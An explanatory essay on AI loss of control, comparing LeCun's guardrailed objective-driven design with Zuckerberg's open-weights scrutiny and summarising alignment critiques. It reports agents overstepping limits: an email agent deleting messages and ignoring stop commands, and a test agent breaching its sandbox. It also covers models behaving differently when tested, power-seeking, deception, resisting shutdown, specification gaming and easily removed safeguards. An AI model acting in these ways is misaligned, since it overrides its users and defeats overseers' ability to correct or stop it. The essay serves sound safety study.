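# Open-source scrutiny and safety by design: Meta's answer to loss of control over AI

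## Loss of control and the two remedies Meta's leaders proposed

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions they do not want. From 2022 onwards, two leaders of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, proposed remedies. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, proposed a new kind of system that could pursue only the objectives its builders had given it, including safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, proposed publishing AI models so that many people outside the company could find their flaws and help repair them.

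### What loss of control means

An accident at Meta shows loss of control on a small scale. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced AI, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent from outside Meta. An agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. Yue told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly (2026) reported. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger. The record of the session grew too long for the model to take in at once, so the software condensed it, a step called compaction. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent began clearing the inbox.

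Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. She had to go to the computer hosting the agent to end the run, "like I was defusing a bomb", as she wrote in a post quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, but the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

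For a short while, then, Yue's usual means of stopping an AI system failed, but she did stop it. Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned with cases where people have no way left to do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for such an outcome. The system must have abilities that could undermine control, such as evading monitoring or carrying out long plans; it must tend to use them in that way; and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Yue's agent had some opportunity, since it could reach her mailbox and delete messages. Nothing in her account suggests that it hid its actions or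 tried to keep itself running.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe version is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues themselves concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but that was before a run of incidents in the summer. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that similar things had already happened at its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. Configuration errors caused the Meta and Anthropic incidents, whereas at OpenAI an agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.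 The OpenAI case is more relevant to loss of control because the agent got past a barrier, though leaving a test environment is much less serious than becoming impossible to shut down.

Alignment, a related idea, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, whereas control means being able to adjust or halt the system when it does something else. A system can be misaligned even when its instructions have no faults. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. People also disagree about whose intentions should count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular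 communities or society as a whole, while Zuckerberg, in his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, wants agents to share the goals of the person using them rather than the company's.

### Misuse, and why the two fears need separate answers

Misuse is deliberate harm by a person using an AI system as a tool. The system may be working exactly as its user wishes, for instance when a criminal has it write scam messages. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, and they place loss of control under malfunctions. The categories overlap in one case, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

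A remedy for loss of control can be useless against misuse, and vice versa. Perfect obedience would end the fear of runaway machines, but it would also give criminals a more dependable tool. Restricting who may use a model makes misuse harder, but it does not make the model obey those who still have access.

In his open letter of July 2024, as TIME reported, Zuckerberg separated unintentional from intentional harm. He relied on scrutiny to address unintentional harm, arguing that transparent systems are easier to examine and improve. Against intentional harm, he relied on governments and large institutions, which would have more computing power than criminals and could use their own AI to hold them in check. LeCun (2024) made a similar division in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024. He answered the question about bad people with powerful AI by predicting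 that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take their systems down. To the fear of machines taking over, he replied, "We will design its goals and guardrails."

Problems arise when support for one answer is used to argue for the other. Zuckerberg cited the security record of open-source software as evidence that scrutiny prevents unintentional harm. But security in that sense mostly means resistance to human intruders, and a program that is very hard to break into can still do things its owner never wanted. The argument about computing power also has a gap when extended to loss of control, because it relies on the assumption that the defenders' AI will do what they ask. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg extends it this way, proposing a "balance of power" among many AI systems as the answer both to misuse and to keeping AI under human control.

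### Training, weights and open release

Both remedies respond to the way companies build today's AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers show the model an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece. According to LeCun's slides, a typical model in early 2024 had between one billion and 500 billion weights and was pre-trained on one to two trillion such pieces. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds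 of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text nobody would want from a public service. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. They may train it on examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind that rate well. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

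Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, so there is no separate safety part that an engineer could inspect or lock. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again in the opposite direction, and this second round takes far fewer resources than the first. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, although those researchers wanted to add abilities, not remove safeguards.

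Most of Meta's competitors kept their models' weights private while Zuckerberg was making his case. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent requests to models on those companies' computers, so the companies could watch for abuse, bar users or quickly change the models. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the weights, run the models on their own machines and alter them.

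Open source is a stricter term from ordinary software. It means that anyone may freely study, change and share a program, and in AI it would normally cover the training code and data as well as the weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, Llama does not usually qualify, because Meta attached restrictive licence conditions and released the code for running the models but not for training them. Zuckerberg and LeCun still called the Llama models open source, so in most of Meta's statements the phrase means open weights.

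With a model's weights, a researcher can test the model without the company's permission, examine its internal workings and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Without the training data and code, the researcher often can't trace a bad behaviour to its cause. Someone reading the source code of a conventional program may find the faulty line and correct it, but a model's weights are a list of several billion numbers with no such lines.

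### LeCun, Zuckerberg and their proposals

LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, became chief AI scientist in 2018 and left at the end of 2025. Hinton and Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, came to regard loss of control as a serious danger, but LeCun did not. In his Harvard slides, he dismissed the idea of a robot takeover as "a mistaken projection of human nature on machines", arguing that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate.

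LeCun thought safety required a different kind of machine. His proposed system, objective-driven AI, would predict the results of possible actions and search for the plan that best met objectives people had built into it. Some objectives would describe the task, and others, the guardrails, would penalize harmful plans and could not be changed by the system. Such a system would be controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", unlike language models. LeCun drew the same contrast in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed.

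Zuckerberg's remedy concerns what a company does with a model after building it. Meta would publish the weights, outside developers and researchers would test the model in more ways than Meta's own staff could, and the company and its users would then fix the problems they found. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it said it expected outsiders to be "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

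Neither proposal depends on the other, since a company could build LeCun's guarded system and keep its details secret, or publish a model with no guardrails. In his lecture, LeCun said that language models of the current type "are not controllable" and could not become so without a major redesign, and he listed Llama 2 among the open models of that type. By his account, then, Meta had published a system that lacked the safety he was calling for. Meta's releases of August 2026 show that even closely related models can be released on different terms. Meta trained the small Muse Glimmer models on the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger proprietary system, as Fortune (2026) explained. It released Glimmer openly but offered developers only access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest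 AI risk*.

LeCun wanted both remedies, but his main argument for openness in the lecture had little to do with losing control of AI. He argued that AI assistants would come to hold all human knowledge and that, unless the underlying models were open, a few companies on the American West Coast or in China would control everyone's culture. He connected the two remedies in a single line about policy, where he predicted that developers would share guardrail objectives "for safety". He did not mention that publishing a guarded design would let outsiders remove the guardrails as well as check them. Even if the AI system cannot change a guardrail, a person who has downloaded the system and can edit its code may be able to change it easily.

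### What would have to be true

LeCun's remedy works only if built-in objectives would keep a system controllable. Engineers would have to express "do no harm" in a form that a machine can calculate, and the machine would have to predict the consequences of its actions well enough for the calculation to be useful. The agent with the coin illustrates the risk of objectives that a system learns in training. Writing an objective explicitly avoids that risk, but the written objective can still fail to capture what the engineers meant.

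Zuckerberg's remedy depends first on whether publication exposes the flaws that matter. Bengio and colleagues accept that open weights let more people look for flaws, which makes discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Flaws relevant to loss of control may be among the harder ones to find. According to the same report, models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test can pass many examinations. OpenClaw was open source and Yue had tried it for weeks before her accident, but the fault appeared only when she gave it a bigger inbox. The fault was in the handling of the agent's memory, which an examination of the model's weights alone would not have covered.

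Somebody must also be able to fix the flaws that others find. The operator of a closed model can correct it for every user at once. A developer that has published weights can release a better version but cannot recall the old one or make anybody switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Developers can do more before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may reduce useful abilities.

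This weakens Zuckerberg's case more for deliberate misuse than for loss of control. A person whose agent ignores the command to stop has good reason to install a corrected version, but someone who has removed a model's refusals in order to misuse it will keep the old copy.

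## LeCun's objective-driven design and its built-in guardrails, 2022 to 2025

LeCun's safety proposal came out of research on why machines need so much more practice than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers put self-driving systems through millions of simulated trials and still get a less reliable driver. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a February blog post, outlined his answer. Four months later, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) set it out in full. A machine should first learn how the world works, mostly by watching, and then use what it has learned to plan. LeCun called the text a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere. The planning method, for instance, comes from control engineering, where engineers have used it to predict the effects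 of actions since the 1950s.

Safety takes up very little of the paper, which mentions guardrails only in passing. The design had hardly changed by the time LeCun lectured at MIT in July 2023, but he now called part of it a "guardrail objective" and presented the whole as a route to AI that is "steerable and safe". He was therefore claiming safety for a machine he had first designed to be more capable.

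### The modules

LeCun divided the system into modules with separate jobs. A kitchen robot that has to bring a bread knife to the table can illustrate them.

The perception module uses cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world. It keeps what matters for the task, such as the positions of the knife, the table and the people in the room.

The world model predicts the results of an action. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as the rest of a person half hidden by a refrigerator door. LeCun considered it the most complex module and thought learning to build and train it might be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades.

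The intrinsic cost is a fixed formula that assigns each state a number, higher for worse states. LeCun compared the number to discomfort. For a robot, it might rise when a joint is overloaded, the battery is low or a person nearby is in pain, and fall when the robot stands upright or people around it are happy. Guardrails belong in this formula. LeCun wrote that it must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" because otherwise the machine's behaviour could drift. A system that could adjust its own cost could lower the number by changing the formula instead of doing its job.

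A separate module, the critic, learns to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later. For example, a knife at the edge of a counter has hurt nobody yet, but it may soon fall. To train the critic, the system stores past states and the costs that followed them in a short-term memory. The critic estimates the later cost from the earlier state, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the recorded cost. With the critic, the world model doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time. But only part of the cost is fixed, because engineers can freeze the formula for harm while the system's long-range forecast of harm is learned and may have been learned badly.

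The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. It can work in two ways, which LeCun compared to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking. In the slow way, the actor tries out plans on the world model and compares their costs. In the fast way, a trained network chooses an action directly from perception. The system can train this network to copy its earlier plans, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. The fast way doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose the action, so no guardrail assesses the action beforehand. LeCun's later claims about guardrails apply to the slow way, and to the fast way only as far as the network copies those plans accurately.

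The configurator prepares all the other modules for the task in hand. It chooses subgoals and sets the weight of each term in the cost:

Intrinsic cost = u₁ × IC₁ + u₂ × IC₂ + … + uₖ × ICₖ

Each IC is a fixed term, such as pain or low battery, and each u is a weight that the configurator can change. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments could make the machine's basic drives, including its guardrails, "difficult to control", and he suggested using only simple weights for this part of the cost. But a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect, even if its formula is permanent, and the paper sets no minimum weight. LeCun called the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into steps.

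### The joint embedding predictive architecture

To plan, the machine needs a world model that predicts well. LeCun worked for years on training such models to predict the next frames of a video, and concluded that this fails if the model has to predict every pixel. He gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Speaking by video link to a hall he could not see, he said he could guess that most of the seats were taken, but nobody could predict every face or the texture of the carpet.

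His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract features of what comes next. Training uses pairs of inputs, such as a video clip x and the clip y that follows it. One network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers called a representation, and another encoder does the same for y. A third network, the predictor, then tries to work out the representation of y from that of x. Its error is the distance between the two:

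Error = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Here s_x and s_y are the two representations, and z stands for whatever x does not reveal about the future. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Trying both values gives the system two plausible futures instead of a blurred average. The representations can keep the car's position and speed and omit the trees along the road.

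If training only minimized the prediction error, both encoders could produce the same numbers for every clip. The error would then be zero, but the representations would contain no information about the clips. Researchers call this failure collapse. To prevent it, training also pushes each representation to keep as much information about its clip as possible. It also limits how much information z can carry, because otherwise the predictor could ignore x and copy the answer from z.

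In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare the idea with the gas laws, which let a physicist calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Leaving out more detail also allows predictions further ahead, so LeCun proposed stacking several JEPAs. His example in lectures was a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, the level below plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, and the lowest levels control the muscles. His diagrams show guardrails at every level.

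By the time of his Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun had results for parts of this design. A JEPA trained on images had outperformed a method that reconstructs missing pixels when researchers froze both networks and tested how well their representations worked for recognising objects. A version trained on video did well at recognising actions. These tests did not show whether a system could plan safely, for example when moving a knife. LeCun said his team was still working on hierarchical planning, at the level of toy problems, and experiments with robots came later.

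JEPA also affects the guardrails, because a cost formula can only penalise what the representation contains. The encoder can safely omit the leaves on a tree, but if it omits a hand under a tea towel, no guardrail can protect the hand. The 2022 paper includes a technique that might help, in which engineers add extra outputs during training to force the representation to keep chosen information. LeCun suggested this for information relevant to the machine's tasks, but it could also be used for information relevant to safety.

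### How the system plans

Planning starts with an observation x, which the encoder turns into a description of the present state:

s(0) = Enc(x)

For each candidate sequence of actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1), the world model predicts one state after another:

s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

The system then scores the predicted states and chooses the sequence with the lowest total:

Total cost = Task(s(T)) + w₁ × G₁ + w₂ × G₂ + …

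The task cost measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Each G is the cost of one guardrail, added up over all the predicted states, and each w is that guardrail's weight. The division into task and guardrails comes from LeCun's lectures, and the weighting comes from his paper. Including every predicted state matters because a plan might hurt someone along the way and still end harmlessly.

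LeCun wanted all the modules to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in each action would raise or lower the total cost. It can then improve a rough plan step by step instead of trying every possible sequence of actions. Where costs jump, or where the choice is between a few distinct options, it can use search methods like those in chess programs. Once it has a good plan, the robot carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again and makes a new plan. If someone steps towards the knife, the next plan starts from that person's new position.

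Replanning can correct for many small mistakes in the world model, but not for one that leads to harm in the next movement. Because the search looks for the lowest predicted cost, it also tends to favour plans whose dangers the world model underestimates. LeCun's lists of unsolved problems in both lectures included planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where predictions are uncertain.

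### Penalties and constraints

A guardrail can enter this calculation as a penalty, which raises the cost of a harmful plan, or as a constraint, which rules it out. Suppose the kitchen robot can carry the knife slowly around the people in the room or quickly between them. The slow plan has a task cost of 5 and no risk of harm, while the quick plan has a task cost of 2 and a 10% risk.

| | Slow plan | Quick plan |
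|---|---|---|
| Task cost | 5 | 2 |
| Risk of harm | 0% | 10% |
| Total cost with a harm weight of 20 | 5 | 2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 |
| Total cost with a harm weight of 50 | 5 | 2 + 50 × 0.1 = 7 |
| With a constraint of at most 5% risk | allowed | excluded |

The robot walks between the people at a weight of 20 and goes around them at 50, with the switch at 30. The mathematics doesn't determine the right weight, so someone has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk of injury. The constraint excludes the quick plan no matter how much time it would save, but someone must still choose the 5% limit.

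If a chair blocks the slow route, a robot with only a penalty will take the quick route however large the penalty, because no other plan is left. A robot with a constraint has no permitted plan, so its designers must have given it something safe to do instead. Stopping would be safe for a robot in a kitchen but not for a car on a motorway.

Neither form helps if the prediction is wrong. If the world model predicts a 4% risk for the quick plan when the real risk is 10%, the plan passes the 5% limit. It also wins under the heavier penalty, with a total of 2 + 50 × 0.04 = 4.

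LeCun described the guardrails sometimes as penalties and sometimes as constraints. In his 2022 paper they are penalties, because the equations add up weighted terms. In his MIT slides, he wrote that guardrail modules "implement constraints" and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". By July 2025, Digital Watch recorded him describing a system that "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and in optimisation "subject to" introduces a constraint. Ordinary penalties can't guarantee that the guardrails will hold, since a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. Engineers could come close to a constraint by making the penalty rise very steeply near a limit, but the 2022 paper doesn't specify limits of this kind.

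LeCun's slides allow planning for either the average or the worst case. The table uses averages, so the robot counts a one-in-ten chance of injury as a tenth of an injury. If it planned for the worst case, it would count the whole injury, and the quick plan's total would be 2 + 20 = 22 even with the lower weight. The worst case is hard to find, however. With two possible outcomes at each step, 20 steps produce more than a million futures, so the system has to sample some of them. Ten random samples would miss a 10% danger about a third of the time.

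### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun's slogan refers to building safety rules into the procedure that selects actions, so that the planner scores each plan it considers against them. An engineer could add a guardrail or raise its weight without retraining the world model. A fine-tuned chatbot has no separate step that scores plans against safety rules. In the interview transcribed by Digital Watch, LeCun said that a language model gets its objective from the user's prompt, which he called "a very weak specification" because its effect depends entirely on the model's training. In the conversation with Manyika, he added that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions but will always miss some rarer ones.

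LeCun also proposed a different design for chatbots. In the version he presented at MIT, the system would first plan the content of an answer as an abstract representation, choosing the one with the lowest cost for the task and for guardrails on factual accuracy, toxicity and style. A language model would then turn the plan into words. He argued that this would remove the need for fine-tuning on human ratings. However, because a language model would still write the final text, the guardrails would check the plan but not necessarily the wording.

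LeCun also had a mathematical argument against models that produce one piece of text, or token, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed".

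The formula holds only if the error rate stays constant and mistakes cannot be corrected. It therefore does not apply to a model that notices an error and goes back, or to a system that produces many answers and keeps the best. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems of the second kind, in which another network rates the answers. LeCun accepts that these systems search for an answer, but he calls the method primitive and no longer counts them as pure language models. Language models have since completed long proofs and programming tasks, so the formula was a poor forecast of their abilities.

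The same applies to LeCun's point that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. The limit applies to a single token, so a model can get around much of it by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Better performance on proofs does not answer LeCun's separate complaint about control, which is that a model may reason very well and still have no fixed objective that an engineer could inspect.

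### What the guardrails would contain

The phrase "by design" does not specify the design, as LeCun acknowledged. He told Thompson in July 2025 that designing or training the guardrails so that a system does nothing dangerous was "not a solved problem", though he considered it feasible.

He gave his fullest list a month later, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton. At a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton had said that people would not be able to keep much more intelligent machines submissive. He proposed giving the machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, because a child's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as saying that without such an instinct, "we're going to be history".

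LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Geoffrey Hinton's call to give AI nurturing instincts was a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. He wanted to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they could act only to complete objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails, the two main ones being submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported that he also wanted many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

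Hinton and LeCun agreed only in part, although TechSpot presented them as agreeing. Both wanted to build in concern for people. Hinton offered it as a replacement for submission, which he expected to fail, while LeCun included submission among his guardrails. A good mother looks after her child's interests and often refuses what the child demands. A machine with both of LeCun's guardrails would face the same conflict if its owner ordered it to do something that would hurt the owner or somebody else. In his formula, the weights would determine which guardrail took priority, so whoever set them would decide when a machine may disobey.

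The simple rules are much easier to turn into numbers than submission or empathy. A robot can predict the distance between a blade and a person, and engineers can test whether it keeps that distance. Submission requires defining whose orders count and what happens when two people disagree, and empathy requires measuring how other people feel. Alignment researchers had already questioned whether anyone could write such terms into the intrinsic cost.

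One way around the difficulty is to train a guardrail on examples. LeCun listed learned cost modules among the open problems in his Harvard lecture, and in 2025 he spoke of designing or training the guardrails. Engineers could train a harm detector on many scenes and then freeze it so that the machine could not alter it. Freezing would prevent later drift, but it would also preserve any mistake made in training, and the detector could learn the wrong lesson, as the agent in the coin experiment did.

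### Aircraft, laws and animal drives

LeCun expected engineers to find good guardrails gradually. In his slides, he proposed solving the alignment problem through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", meaning isolated environments where mistakes do little damage. He expected machines about as intelligent as a rat or a cat to come well before human-level ones, which would leave time to learn. He also compared the work to making laws, which he described as designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities".

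Legislators amend a law when people find a loophole in it. Guardrails can work the same way only if engineers can revise them, but the 2022 paper rules out external modifications as well as learning. The two ideas are compatible if guardrails stay fixed while a machine is running and engineers change them between versions. This works only if people can still stop the machine and replace it, so trial and error can't fix a failure that takes this ability away.

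LeCun used aircraft to illustrate how safe AI could be, telling Thompson that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries and AI is hardly regulated at all. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval, and that chatbots do not because they pose little risk of major harm.

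His figure for aircraft is based on decades of flights and accident investigations. Nobody had such a record for objective-driven AI in 2025, since no general system of that kind existed. The comparison works better as a goal for engineers than as an estimate of risk. It also supports Thompson's point, because outside inspection helped make aviation so safe.

In his LinkedIn post, LeCun described guardrails as the machine equivalent of instincts. Evolution gave many species a drive to protect their young, and as a side effect humans and other animals often care for helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. LeCun took this to show that a built-in drive can produce kindness well beyond its original purpose. It also means that a drive can have effects its purpose doesn't predict, which an engineer would want to know about in advance.

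The same reasoning supports LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, though he offered no data for it in his slides. If all of a machine's motives derive from its cost function, it will have an urge to dominate only if someone puts one there. LeCun did expect such machines to "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", since a critic that predicts high costs works somewhat like fear. But these emotions would depend on the costs that engineers had chosen.

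Hinton's worry applies even to AI systems with no urge to dominate, because control can be useful for almost any task. He expected AI systems to try to "get more control", as quoted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). The kitchen robot cannot deliver the knife if someone switches it off halfway, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch may have a lower task cost. Under LeCun's formula, the robot will reject that plan only if the guardrail for submission detects the problem and carries enough weight.

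## Why alignment researchers doubted the guardrails, 2022 to 2025

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knew how to write guardrails that would keep a machine like LeCun's under human control. Byrnes shared many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI would work, and he accepted that the design might lead to controllable machines. He objected to the intrinsic cost, the fixed formula that scores each state of the world. LeCun's 2022 paper gives a few sentences of suggestions for this formula and no code.

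Both men were arguing about a machine that did not exist. In June 2023 LeCun told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that he wasn't worried because he had a solution. He described it as "a potential solution, which we haven't built", and said he therefore didn't know whether it worked.

### From built-in drives to the pursuit of power

Byrnes starts with three drives that LeCun suggested for the intrinsic cost: hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose a robot's hunger is a cost that rises as its battery runs down, and its world model predicts that people may not recharge it. Plans that secure electricity then have a lower cost than plans that leave recharging to people. The robot might sweet-talk its owners into plugging it in, or move to a place where it can recharge without asking. Similarly, a cost for pain favours plans that stop people from causing any, and curiosity favours plans that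 let the robot seek new experiences without permission. Seeking power and deceiving people can both help to keep the cost low, even though no engineer made either a goal.

Systems with very different final goals can benefit from the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing their goals. Alignment researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

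Byrnes did not think engineers could solve the problem by removing the three drives. The machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful tasks, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. He also doubted that treating the machines well would be enough. Human employees feel hunger and pain and can still be excellent colleagues, but most of them also care about other people. Without such motives, he argued, a machine would behave like a sociopath and cooperate only while it benefited.

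LeCun's paper also includes kinder drives, which tie the cost to the happiness, praise and pain of people nearby. Because the paper gives no method for measuring them, Byrnes worked out a plausible one. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. Engineers would combine each frame's scores into one, train a network to predict that score for new frames, and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost.

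Byrnes then imagined a scene that would score almost perfectly. The robot has strapped people into beds and put them on heroin drips, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The network might give full marks for company, joy and praise, and record no pain. Byrnes argued that nothing in the formula rules this out, though he didn't claim that the robot would necessarily pursue it, and noted that he himself was not trying to get heroin. He saw no strong reason to expect the kind drives to outweigh the selfish ones.

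A robot would need a lot of ability to respond to a low battery by deceiving people. It would have to predict what people will decide, plan far ahead and work out that misleading them is easier than asking. A robot that plans only the next few seconds of carrying a knife can't do this. Byrnes was writing about machines capable of human-level scientific research, so his argument applies much more to the later stages of LeCun's programme than to the early ones.

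### Writing down what people mean

Byrnes called it an open technical problem to find any intrinsic cost that would give engineers strong reason to expect a machine to be both controllable and capable of difficult work. He thought a solution probably existed, since human brains sometimes produce kind people, but he considered this weak evidence because kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other humans.

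Some safety rules are much harder to formalise than others. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that engineers routinely write formal safety rules for robots that must avoid collisions or drones that must stay within a safe region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write formally, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. LeCun's guardrails for submission and empathy are likewise much harder to formalise than his rule about knives.

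LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design. In an October 2019 debate on Facebook, he argued that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. His main opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Next Web (2019) covered the debate, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the thread.

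LeCun's example was Facebook, which had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system connected to billions of people, even though LeCun thought only very stupid people would do that with a powerful machine. Facebook did change the objective, as LeCun's approach requires. But its software did not make plans about its own future, so the example is weak evidence about correcting a machine that does.

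### Satisfying the formula and missing the point

Even a carefully written objective may have gaps that a planner can exploit. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare it to searching for legal loopholes, which people work hard to find when they stand to gain. If the kitchen robot's guardrail counts the pained faces in its camera images, for example, the robot can lower the count by looking away.

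Byrnes gave a stranger example. A robot that gets its kindness score from video may find that films of happy people improve the score. It could then edit the films and discover that some odd texture scores better than any real person. That texture would be an adversarial example, an input that causes a network to give a badly wrong answer. Normally an attacker has to search for one, but here the robot's own planner would do the searching. Plans to stop people from switching off the film would score well too.

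Dalrymple and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The number of pained faces may track harm well in an ordinary kitchen but stop tracking it once a machine works to reduce that number.

LeCun proposed adding another guardrail. Engineers could penalise looking away or forbid the robot to edit films, which would fix the faults they had noticed. Byrnes doubted that such patches would be enough, because the planner would keep searching for any remaining gaps. Bengio had already argued in 2019 that as agents become smarter, they find gaps more easily and their mistakes do more harm, so people have less time to react.

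One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's abstract representation instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the problem less severe but pointed out that the representation changes as the world model learns, while the guardrail formula that reads it must stay fixed. If training moves the information about a person's position to a different part of the representation, the formula may read something else. A reader suggested letting the world model change only very slowly or between versions of the machine. That would keep the guardrail matched to the representation, but the robot would learn much less from its daily experience.

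### A critic trained on past harm

The critic, which learns to forecast future cost, can be wrong even if the intrinsic cost is perfect. It learns from situations the machine has already encountered, but the planner uses it to judge new ones. Byrnes worried most about machines able to invent technology, since some of their options would be unlike anything in their memory. If the critic mistakenly rates one of those options as harmless, the planner is more likely to choose it.

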